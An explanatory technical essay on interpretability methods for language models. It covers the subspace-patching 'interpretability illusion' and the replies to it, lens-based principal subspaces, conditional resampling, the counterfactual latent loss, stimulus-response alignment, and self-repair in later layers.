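Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find the other name and predict it. The multi-layer perceptron in layer 8 lies between these two groups but seemed to contribute little.

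They used distributed alignment search to find one direction inside this perceptron and another in the hidden state after layer 8. The search looked for directions that, when swapped, would make the model act as if the two names had changed places. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates.

The table shows how much of the logit difference between the correct and the incorrect name each swap removed, and how often it made the model predict the incorrect name. A figure above 100% means that the incorrect name had the higher logit on average. The connected part of a direction is what remains after projecting out everything that has no effect on the next components.

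| Swapped activation | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Perceptron, fitted direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Hidden state, all entries | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Hidden state, fitted direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
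| Its disconnected part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping the perceptron's activations along one direction removes nearly half of the logit difference, although swapping all of them makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminates most of the single direction's effect, even though that part can't affect the output by itself. This matches the toy network. The perceptron has 3,072 activations and its output only 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected. A direction within them could easily vary with the names without affecting the output.

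By contrast, removing the disconnected part of the direction in the hidden state makes little difference. This direction is also close to the one that most shifts the later heads' attention between the names. Their cosine similarity is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. "Disconnected" has a looser meaning here. Other components can read the rest of the hidden state, so Makelov and colleagues had to define the term relative to the three most important of those later heads.

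They also replaced the perceptron's weights with random matrices and still found a direction inside it that affected behaviour even more than the original. A random perceptron has learned nothing about names, so a successful swap can't be evidence that the perceptron computes anything about them. The information comes from the hidden state that feeds the perceptron, and the direction exists because of linear algebra.

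This is why they expect the illusion in any perceptron between two components that communicate through the hidden state. They also found it in factual recall in GPT-2 XL. A fitted direction could make the model complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome", but the effect vanished without the disconnected part. They suggest this explains why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't appear to store it.

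#### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the definition of an illusion is too broad. Intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, so a test based on it may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

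The toy network supports the first objection. Suppose we take the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 as one axis, and (1, −1, 2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3 as the other two. The second axis is disconnected, because its value varies with x but has no effect on the output. The third is dormant, because its value is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. The first now carries the whole signal. The original h₃ is a combination of the second and third axes, so in this basis h₃ is the illusory direction.

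Makelov and colleagues concede this about their toy network, but argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as a perceptron and the hidden state that bypasses it. Heads and perceptrons appear to do different kinds of work, so an explanation that mixes them would be less principled. They also admit that there is no agreed definition of a true mechanistic explanation, and that the perceptron might contain two subspaces whose contributions cancel. They consider such cancellation unlikely because it would have to occur in nearly every perceptron between two communicating components.

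I find the random-weight result harder to explain away than the decomposition into disconnected and dormant parts, because it doesn't depend on a choice of axes.

 The second objection could still apply to it, since a flexible enough search may find a working direction almost anywhere.

### Directions found by ablating a lens

Any direction that produces the target behaviour, even an illusory one, satisfies the objective of distributed alignment search. CBE has no target behaviour, but its objective can also reward a mixture of disconnected and dormant directions.

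To see this, take a linear lens with output ⟨w, h⟩ and measure influence by the squared change in that output, which KL divergence resembles for small changes. Mean-ablating a direction v changes the output by ⟨h̄ − h, v⟩⟨w, v⟩, so its influence is

σ(v) = Var(⟨h, v⟩) · ⟨w, v⟩²

The first factor is the variation along v and the second is the lens's sensitivity to v. The two can have different sources. If d is a disconnected direction with variance s² and m is a dormant one with weight g, each has an influence of zero, but (d + m)/√2 has an influence of s²g²/4. The same formula accounts for how the outlier dimension drew CBE towards a diagonal.

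However, CBE searches for more than one direction. The other diagonal, (d − m)/√2, has the same influence and is orthogonal to the first, so a later search can find it. Together, the two diagonals span d and m. Swapping this whole subspace copies the donor's value along m, which equals the base's, so the illusion disappears.

In the toy network, for example, if the lens is the network's output and x has a variance of 1, the most influential direction is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Its influence is 4.3, compared with 1 for h₃. Swapping along it alone changes the output from x to x + 2.08(x′ − x), more than twice the correct change. Swapping along both this direction and the second one that CBE finds gives the natural hidden state (x′, 0, x′) and the correct output, x′.

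This correction works only if both members of a pair are in the top ten. A real hidden state may contain many such pairs with unequal influence, and the cutoff could split some of them. Using a larger subspace does not guarantee that the correction works either, since Makelov and colleagues found the illusion with fitted subspaces of 100 dimensions, where it was slightly stronger than with one dimension.

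The illusion is less of a threat to the principal subspace for two other reasons. First, the swap edits the hidden state itself, through which every earlier update at that position must pass. Makelov and colleagues recommend such bottlenecks because no signal can bypass the edit at that position. Second, a dormant direction could make the lens and model falsely agree only if it affected both in the same way. The lens can't learn from training how the model responds to a value that never varies in the training data, so any agreement there would have to come from what the two share by construction, such as the unembedding matrix.

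The illusion is therefore possible for directions found by ablating a lens, but less likely than for directions fitted to behaviour inside a perceptron. Makelov and colleagues tested directions from distributed alignment search, attention gradients and fact editing, not from a lens, so their percentages don't apply to directions found with one.

### Donors that share a feature

One remedy is conditional resampling, which draws donors that match the base in some relevant respect. Causal scrubbing does this when an explanation includes a claim about what a part computes. Comparing matched and unmatched donors can be informative, as a study of a maze-solving network shows.

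*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studies a network trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and in new mazes the network sometimes goes to the corner and ignores the cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and identified 11 channels that track the location of the cheese.

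They then replaced the activations of all 11 channels with those from another maze and checked whether the most likely action changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

The 11% is a useful baseline because those donors have the cheese in the same place as the base but come from a maze with different walls, so cheese location can't explain the changes. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also carry a little information about other things that affects behaviour. The changes could also come from unnatural combinations of the 11 channels with the other 117, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

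We also can't attribute the remaining 29 percentage points entirely to the network's normal use of the cheese's location. Moving the actual cheese redirected the network more effectively than editing the channels, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too. Unlike a matched donor, an unmatched donor conflicts with the location encoded in those parts, so unmatched swaps may cause more disruption as well as more change in the relevant information.

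Conditional resampling requires the researcher to know which feature to match and to have its label for every potential donor. Matching on the wrong feature may not prevent the problem. In the ReLU network, [1, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 1, 0] both belong to class A, so matching donors by class would still permit the swap that activates unit 3. Matching by the second coordinate would prevent that swap, but the only possible donor for [0, 1, 1, 0] would then be the same state, so swapping would test nothing.

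The principal subspace has no labelled feature to match donors by, but we could match them by something observable, such as the current token or the lens's top prediction. Donors with the same current token would conflict less with the complement. Donors with the same top prediction would provide a baseline like the 11%, because swapping between them should change the lens's output relatively little. If the model's output still changed greatly, either the lens and the later layers use the information in the subspace differently, or the later layers are reacting to the mismatch with the complement.

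### Training the subspace to stay natural

Grant and colleagues instead change the subspace so that swaps produce more natural states. They use the counterfactual latent loss, a penalty that Grant introduced in earlier work. Suppose a swap should give a state in which one variable has the value u and another has the value w. The counterfactual latent vector, h_CL, is the average of natural hidden states that already have both values. The penalty for the edited state h̃ is

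L_CL = ½‖h̃ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h̃, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine similarity. It is small when the edited state is close to the natural average and points in the same direction.

They first added this penalty to Boundless DAS in a language model with seven billion parameters. A small weight on the penalty reduced the earth mover's distance between edited and natural states, while the swaps still produced the intended behaviour about as often as before. The existing dataset contained few natural examples with the required combinations of values, so they had to generate a suitable text for each intervention.

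They also tested a version that penalises divergence only within the subspaces that represent the variables. They built artificial hidden states with ten classes in a two-by-five grid, plus 16 dimensions of noise, and trained a small network to classify them. Fitting the subspaces to behaviour gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the two meaningful dimensions. Fitting them with the penalty alone reduced it to 0.007. Swaps produced the intended result about equally often, at 99.7% and 99.88%.

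In a further test, they fitted subspaces on one group of classes and evaluated them on another. The subspaces fitted with the penalty performed better. Across 30 training runs, those with a larger distance in training tended to have lower accuracy on the new classes, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. But the runs used three combinations of losses, and the choice of loss may have affected distance and accuracy separately, so the result doesn't establish that the unnatural states caused the errors.

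The penalty requires even more prior knowledge than conditional resampling. The researcher must have a hypothesis about the variables, know their values for each hidden state, and find or create natural examples of every combination that a swap should produce. CBE provides none of these. One could instead modify CBE's search to penalize correlation between the chosen directions and their complement. This needs only the covariance matrix, but it would miss other kinds of dependence.

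The target state that a swap is trained towards can also mislead. In the ReLU network, the average of the two class-A states is [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]. All three units output zero for this average, so its score is zero and the network assigns it to class B. A swap trained towards it would avoid the hidden pathway but would not produce class A. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

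### Checks without labels

Grant and colleagues suggest an audit of ReLU patterns, which needs no variables or labels. It compares the units that are active after an edit with those that are active on natural inputs. In their small network, it reveals unit 3. For a language model, it requires a large sample of natural activations from every later layer. If the sample is too small, a unit that is active on one token in a million might look like a hidden pathway. GPT-2 and Pythia also use a smooth relative of ReLU that rarely gives an exact zero, so the audit would need a threshold for "active". It can't detect contributions that normally cancel, because they don't involve a silent unit.

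Makelov and colleagues' comparison with the full component takes less work. For the principal-subspace swap, it would mean replacing the entire hidden state at the edited position with the donor's and comparing the result with that of swapping only ten directions. If swapping the ten directions had a large effect on the output that pushed it in a way the full replacement didn't, the illusion would be a plausible cause. A somewhat larger effect than the full replacement's would be weak evidence, since even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while replacing the whole hidden state removed 123.6%.

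## What do the changed outputs reveal about the layer?

The lens and the later layers each give one distribution for the original hidden state and another for the swapped one. Belrose and colleagues call the change in the lens's output the stimulus and the change in the model's final output the response, and they ask how well the two agree.

### Subtracting one prediction from another

Comparing the two changes requires a way to subtract distributions. Ordinary subtraction gives one percentage point both for a fall from 50% to 49% and for a fall from 1.1% to 0.1%, although the latter makes the token eleven times less likely. Belrose and colleagues therefore use Aitchison geometry, which the statistician John Aitchison developed for data that consist of proportions. It compares ratios. To subtract an old distribution from a new one, we subtract their logarithms and renormalize:

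p_new − p_old = softmax(log p_new − log p_old)

The result is a distribution. If the swap changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the result is the uniform distribution, which is the zero element of this geometry.

An inner product then measures whether two changes point the same way. Let sᵢ be the change in the log-probability of token i in the lens's output, and rᵢ the change in the model's. The weighted Aitchison inner product of the stimulus S and the response R is

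⟨S, R⟩_w = Σ wᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄)

where s̄ = Σ wᵢsᵢ and r̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Subtracting these averages removes whatever is common to all tokens, since multiplying every probability by the same number and renormalizing changes nothing. The weights wᵢ are the model's output probabilities before the swap. Without them, the tens of thousands of tokens that have almost no chance of coming next would dominate the sum.

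Stimulus-response alignment is the cosine that goes with this inner product:

alignment = ⟨S, R⟩_w / (‖S‖_w ‖R‖_w)

The norm ‖S‖_w is the square root of ⟨S, S⟩_w. Alignment is the correlation coefficient between the two sets of log-probability changes, with each token weighted by its probability. It is 1 when the two changes point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The table works through a vocabulary of three tokens.

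| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Lens, before → after | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.6 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Change in log-probability | −0.69 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Same, minus weighted average | −0.47 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Model, before → after | 0.5 → 0.3 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Change in log-probability | −0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Same, minus weighted average | −0.41 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

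The weighted inner product of the two centred rows is 0.216, and their norms are 0.489 and 0.445, so the alignment is about 0.99. The two changes are identical in percentage points, since both move 20 points from the first token to the second. The alignment is slightly below 1 because the first token's probability falls by half under the lens but by only 40% in the model.

### Tokens that the donor introduces

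Alignment weights each token by its probability before the swap, so tokens that become likely only afterwards count for very little. Suppose the lens and the model both start with almost 50% each on "butter" and "jam" and 0.01% on "dog". After the swap, both give "dog" 50%, but the lens gives "butter" 30% and "jam" 20%, while the model gives them 20% and 30%. The lens correctly predicts the main effect, the rise in "dog", but the alignment is −0.66 because "dog" has a weight of only 0.0001 and the lens is wrong about which of the other two tokens falls more.

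The opposite error is also possible. If the lens moves to "dog" and the model moves to a different new token, but they agree on 30% for "butter" and 20% for "jam", the alignment is still about 0.83.

Random donors probably cause many such cases, because a passage on another subject makes different next words likely. One could instead weight by the average of the model's probabilities before and after the swap. In the first example, this would raise the alignment from −0.66 to above 0.99.

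### Alignment in Pythia 160M

When Belrose and colleagues applied the swap to Pythia 160M, the average alignment rose with depth. It was also somewhat higher at every layer when they used the tuned lens, rather than the logit lens, to derive the subspace and the stimulus.

They take the second result as support for the tuned lens, and it is evidence in its favor, but the comparison changes both the lens and the subspace. The tuned lens might score higher because it reads the same values more accurately, or because the effects of its ten directions happen to be easier to predict. Applying both lenses to the same swaps would separate these explanations.

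Alignment rises with depth partly because fewer layers remain. After the last layer, only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix are left. The logit lens applies these same two operations, so alignment there is 1 whatever the subspace contains. One layer earlier, only one layer's update can make the response differ from the stimulus.

The same problem exists at layers far from the end of the model. If no later layer reacted to the swap, the final hidden state would differ from the normal one only by the vector that the swap added, and the model's last step would turn that state into logits as the logit lens does. Apart from differences in LayerNorm's scaling, the logit lens would have an alignment of 1 even though no later layer had used the subspace. High alignment for the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that later layers use the swapped values.

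The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens is more informative on this point. It suggests that the later layers transform the swapped values and that the tuned lens's learned matrix captures some of the transformation. If the later layers' updates barely changed in response to the swap, the tuned lens would have little room to improve on the logit lens. One could test this directly by holding every later update at its value from the base run and measuring how much of the response remains.

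Low alignment is just as ambiguous. The lens may rely on information that the later layers ignore, the mismatch with the complement may have activated a hidden pathway, or the later layers may use the information for something that a lens can't reproduce. According to Anthropic's summary of its Jacobian lens study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), once "France" is present in the J-space, the part of Claude's internal state that this lens reads, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. If a swap put "France" into a prompt about capitals, a lens's output might shift towards "France" while the model's output shifted towards "Paris". The alignment would be poor even though both outputs depended on the same subspace.

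Unrelated changes would also agree to some extent, since almost any disturbance might move probability from specific words to common ones in both the lens and the model. Comparing each stimulus with the response to a different donor, at the same position in the same base text, would show how much of the alignment arises even between unrelated changes.

### Direction without size

The cosine divides out the size of both changes. If the model's output in the three-token example had moved only a hundredth as far as the lens's in log space, it would have gone from (50%, 30%, 20%) to about (49.8%, 30.2%, 20.0%), and the alignment would have been exactly 1. A subspace can therefore have perfect alignment while having almost no influence on the model's output.

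Because the weights are the model's old probabilities, half of ‖R‖_w² approximates the KL divergence from the old output to the new one, in nats, when the change is small. In the example, half of ‖R‖_w² is 0.099 and the KL divergence is 0.102. Publishing ‖S‖_w and ‖R‖_w with the cosine would restore the size information that the cosine discards. This would take no extra computation, since calculating the cosine already requires both values.

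The average also counts each position equally, however small the changes in output. Where donor and base have nearly the same values in the subspace, the swap barely changes either output, so the cosine compares two tiny changes and small irregularities can determine its sign.

The swap tests what later layers do with the values in the principal subspace, wherever those values came from. They may have been there since layer 2, so the result would not measure the importance of layer ℓ itself, even with the size included. Testing what layer ℓ contributes would require resampling only the update that this layer adds.

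### A lens that keeps the later perceptrons

Li and Janson repeated the comparison with their own optimal constant attention (OCA) lens, which keeps the later perceptrons but replaces the later attention outputs with learned constants. It gives the prediction the model could make if no further information arrived from earlier positions.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,600 entries per hidden state, a tuned lens for one layer has about 2.6 million parameters to learn, and an OCA lens has at most 76,800. The OCA lens is still more accurate: the KL divergence between its prediction and the model's falls below 0.01 at around layer 35, a level the tuned lens doesn't reach even at the last layer.

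Li and Janson measure causal faithfulness in two ways, both on a scale from −1 to 1:

- Magnitude correlation is the correlation, across many interventions, between the average size of the change in the lens's output and the average size of the change in the model's.
- Direction similarity is the average Aitchison similarity of the two changes, that is, stimulus-response alignment.

They applied both measures to five interventions. One adds noise along a random direction, scaled so that the model's output changes by a KL divergence of about 0.2 on average. Another sets the value along a random direction to its mean. Two more do the same along directions that matter to the lens. The fifth, which is closest to the original swap, resamples the whole subspace spanned by the 100 most important directions from their approximate version of causal basis extraction.

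The OCA lens was more faithful than the tuned lens under all five interventions. This agreement helps resolve the ambiguity in the Pythia experiment. In the resampling test, each lens again has its own subspace, so lens and subspace change together. But the random directions come from the covariance of the hidden states and don't depend on either lens. Since the OCA lens also did better with these directions, its advantage can't be due only to a convenient choice of subspace.

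The resampling test also shows that the comparison between lenses doesn't depend on swapping exactly ten directions. A hundred directions are 6% of the hidden state in GPT-2 XL, compared with 1.3% for ten directions in Pythia 160M. But because the lenses, models and methods of finding directions all differ, we can't use the two experiments to determine how alignment changes with the size of the subspace.

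Agreement means something different for the OCA lens, because the lens and the model send the swapped hidden state through the same later perceptrons, so only the attention layers can make their responses differ. High alignment therefore means that the effect of the swap depends little on what the later attention layers read from other positions. High alignment for the tuned lens is stronger evidence of a simple description of how the later layers use the subspace, because that lens has to predict their combined effect with a single matrix.

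### When later layers compensate

Li and Janson, like Belrose and colleagues, compare the lens with the model's final output. Later layers sometimes counteract an ablation (researchers call this self-repair), so the final output can hide much of what happened in earlier layers.

The effect is clearest in experiments that separate direct from total effects. A layer's direct effect on a token's logit is its update's contribution to the final sum, with everything else held fixed. The total effect also includes the resulting changes in later layers. One might expect the total effect of an ablation to be larger, because later layers lose an input they normally rely on.

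In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in a seven-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer. They replaced each layer's output at the last position, one layer at a time, with that layer's values on 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct effect on it.

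The difference came from two reactions. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than usual. On one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 took over part of layer 18's role after layer 18 was ablated. This reaction was named after the Hydra, the mythical beast that grew new heads. The other reaction was in late perceptrons that normally lower the logit of the top token, which lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect predicted 92% of the variance in the compensation, and almost all of the compensation came from the perceptrons.

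A toy model from the same paper shows why an unchanged output is hard to interpret. The output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u and f is a later component. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in two different cases. In one, f always equals −x, so x has no net effect and y is always zero. In the other, f is zero while x is intact, so x supplies the entire answer. When x is missing, f becomes u, and y is still u.

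#### Self-repair on ordinary text

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) comes closer to the conditions of the swap than experiments on factual prompts and whole layers. It resamples single attention heads in several model families, including Pythia, on up to a million tokens of the Pile. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 when random values replace the head's output, the self-repair is 0.3.

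Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no single mechanism is likely to explain self-repair.

Part of it needs no reaction from any head or perceptron. The final LayerNorm divides the hidden state by a factor proportional to its length. If that factor is S in the normal run and S′ after the ablation, the correct token's logit changes by

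Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's contribution of 0.5 disappears, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair.

The hidden state shrinks because the outputs of different components often point in similar directions, and a random replacement doesn't line up with the others. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the final scale factor fell in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced by resampling, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Resampling reduces this problem only a little. The subspace swap preserves the average squared length at the layer where it happens. However, later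 updates may line up less well with the donor's values than with the base's, so the final hidden state can still become shorter.

Rushing and Nanda also discuss why models would repair damage that never occurs in normal use. One possibility is iterative inference, the idea that each layer slightly improves the current prediction. Such a layer would correct part of an earlier error without a dedicated repair mechanism. Belrose and colleagues give some evidence for this idea. At every layer of Pythia 6.9B, the update pointed in a direction that reduces the loss at least 95% of the time, though only slightly. When they removed each of the 32 layers in turn, only removing the first did serious damage.

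Under iterative inference, the layers after the swap would pull the prediction back towards the base text. They could do so because the complement and the earlier positions still come from that text. A swap at an early layer leaves more layers to do this, which may be another reason why alignment is lower at early layers.

#### Backups or counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that most compensation is already going on in the undamaged model, although the term "self-repair" suggests that it starts only after damage. The experiments use prompts that ask whether a statement is true or false, in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed the values of these core neurons in steps, from those on a true statement to those on its false counterpart, and measured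 what selected later components contributed at each step.

An idle backup should contribute nothing until the signal is nearly gone and then switch on. Most of the components changed along a straight line instead:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the component's contribution to the correct answer, λ is the dose, and "own" and γ are constants. The dose is 1 when the core neuron has its normal value, 0 when it is halfway between its values for the two statements, and −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which means they act as counterweights, opposing the core neuron in the normal run and opposing it less as the core signal weakens. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

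This fits McGrath and colleagues' finding that compensation is roughly linear and comes largely from perceptrons that stop suppressing the answer. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, perhaps because reversing a signal, unlike removing one, need not shorten the hidden state. The evidence comes from one question format and a smaller test on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small. The researchers also chose components whose weights favour or suppress words about truth, so the share of counterweights may not be typical.

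In this framework, the size of the change depends on which donor is drawn at random, so the experimenter doesn't control it. If a core neuron has the value 4 on the true statement and 0 on the false one, a donor value of 4 changes nothing, 2 removes the signal, 0 reverses it and −1 goes beyond a reversal. Swapping ten directions makes ten such changes at once, each with its own size. Two studies that both use "resampling" may therefore have applied quite different disturbances.

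Whether compensation distorts the alignment test depends on whether it is always active or switches on only after damage. A tuned lens is trained on normal runs to predict the final output, so it can account for compensation that is always active. If a value along some direction adds 2 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts 0.6, the best tuned lens learns a net effect of 1.4, which a moderate swap would also produce. The logit lens isn't trained, so it would predict 2. Neither lens could account for a backup that switches on only after damage, because it is never active in the training data, and the model would respond less than the tuned lens predicts.

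The ratio ‖R‖_w/‖S‖_w could therefore help distinguish the two, at least for a lens that is accurate on normal text. The cosine alone can't, because compensation lowers it only when some tokens' changes shrink proportionally more than others.

### Opposite errors in an average

The final output can also mislead when researchers average over many inputs, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Causal scrubbing, for example, scores an explanation by average loss. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 on every example, while the scrubbed model has a loss of 1 on half of them and 3 on the rest. Both average 2, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss even though it doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour on any example.

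Redwood Research warns of a realistic case in which a model may use a rule of thumb together with a second mechanism that suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. On examples where the rule does apply, the suppression only hurts performance, so an explanation that omits the suppression makes the scrubbed model do better there. This gain can hide the drop in performance caused by omitting something useful.

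KL divergence between the normal and the changed output avoids such cancellation because it is never negative. In the example, every output that differs from the intact model's would add to the total. Alignment values can still cancel, because they can be negative. An average of 0.5 could mean that every swap has an alignment of 0.5, or that three quarters have an alignment of 1 and the rest −1. The lens would be mediocre in the first case, but in the second it would be right on most tokens and exactly wrong on a recognisable minority, which someone could investigate.

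Individual results vary this much in related experiments. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia 410M. Two heads showed self-repair on average, but single tokens were scattered widely around the trend. The other two showed no clear relation between a head's direct effect on a token and the change when that head was ablated. McGrath and colleagues saw similar variation between donors. Resampling reduced a layer's direct effect to about zero on average across their 15 donor prompts, but single donors gave very different results. An experiment that draws one donor per position can still estimate the overall average well, given enough positions, but it provides little information about any particular position.

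Averaging over ordinary text could apparently miss the J-space, as it could the character-count subspace. According to Anthropic, the J-space's patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations, and it isn't involved in fluent speech, correct grammar or the recall of simple facts. When researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still interacted normally but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". Such an intervention might change the average output very little on a random sample of web pages. Sorting the results by task, or at least by the size of the response, would make the effect easier to notice.
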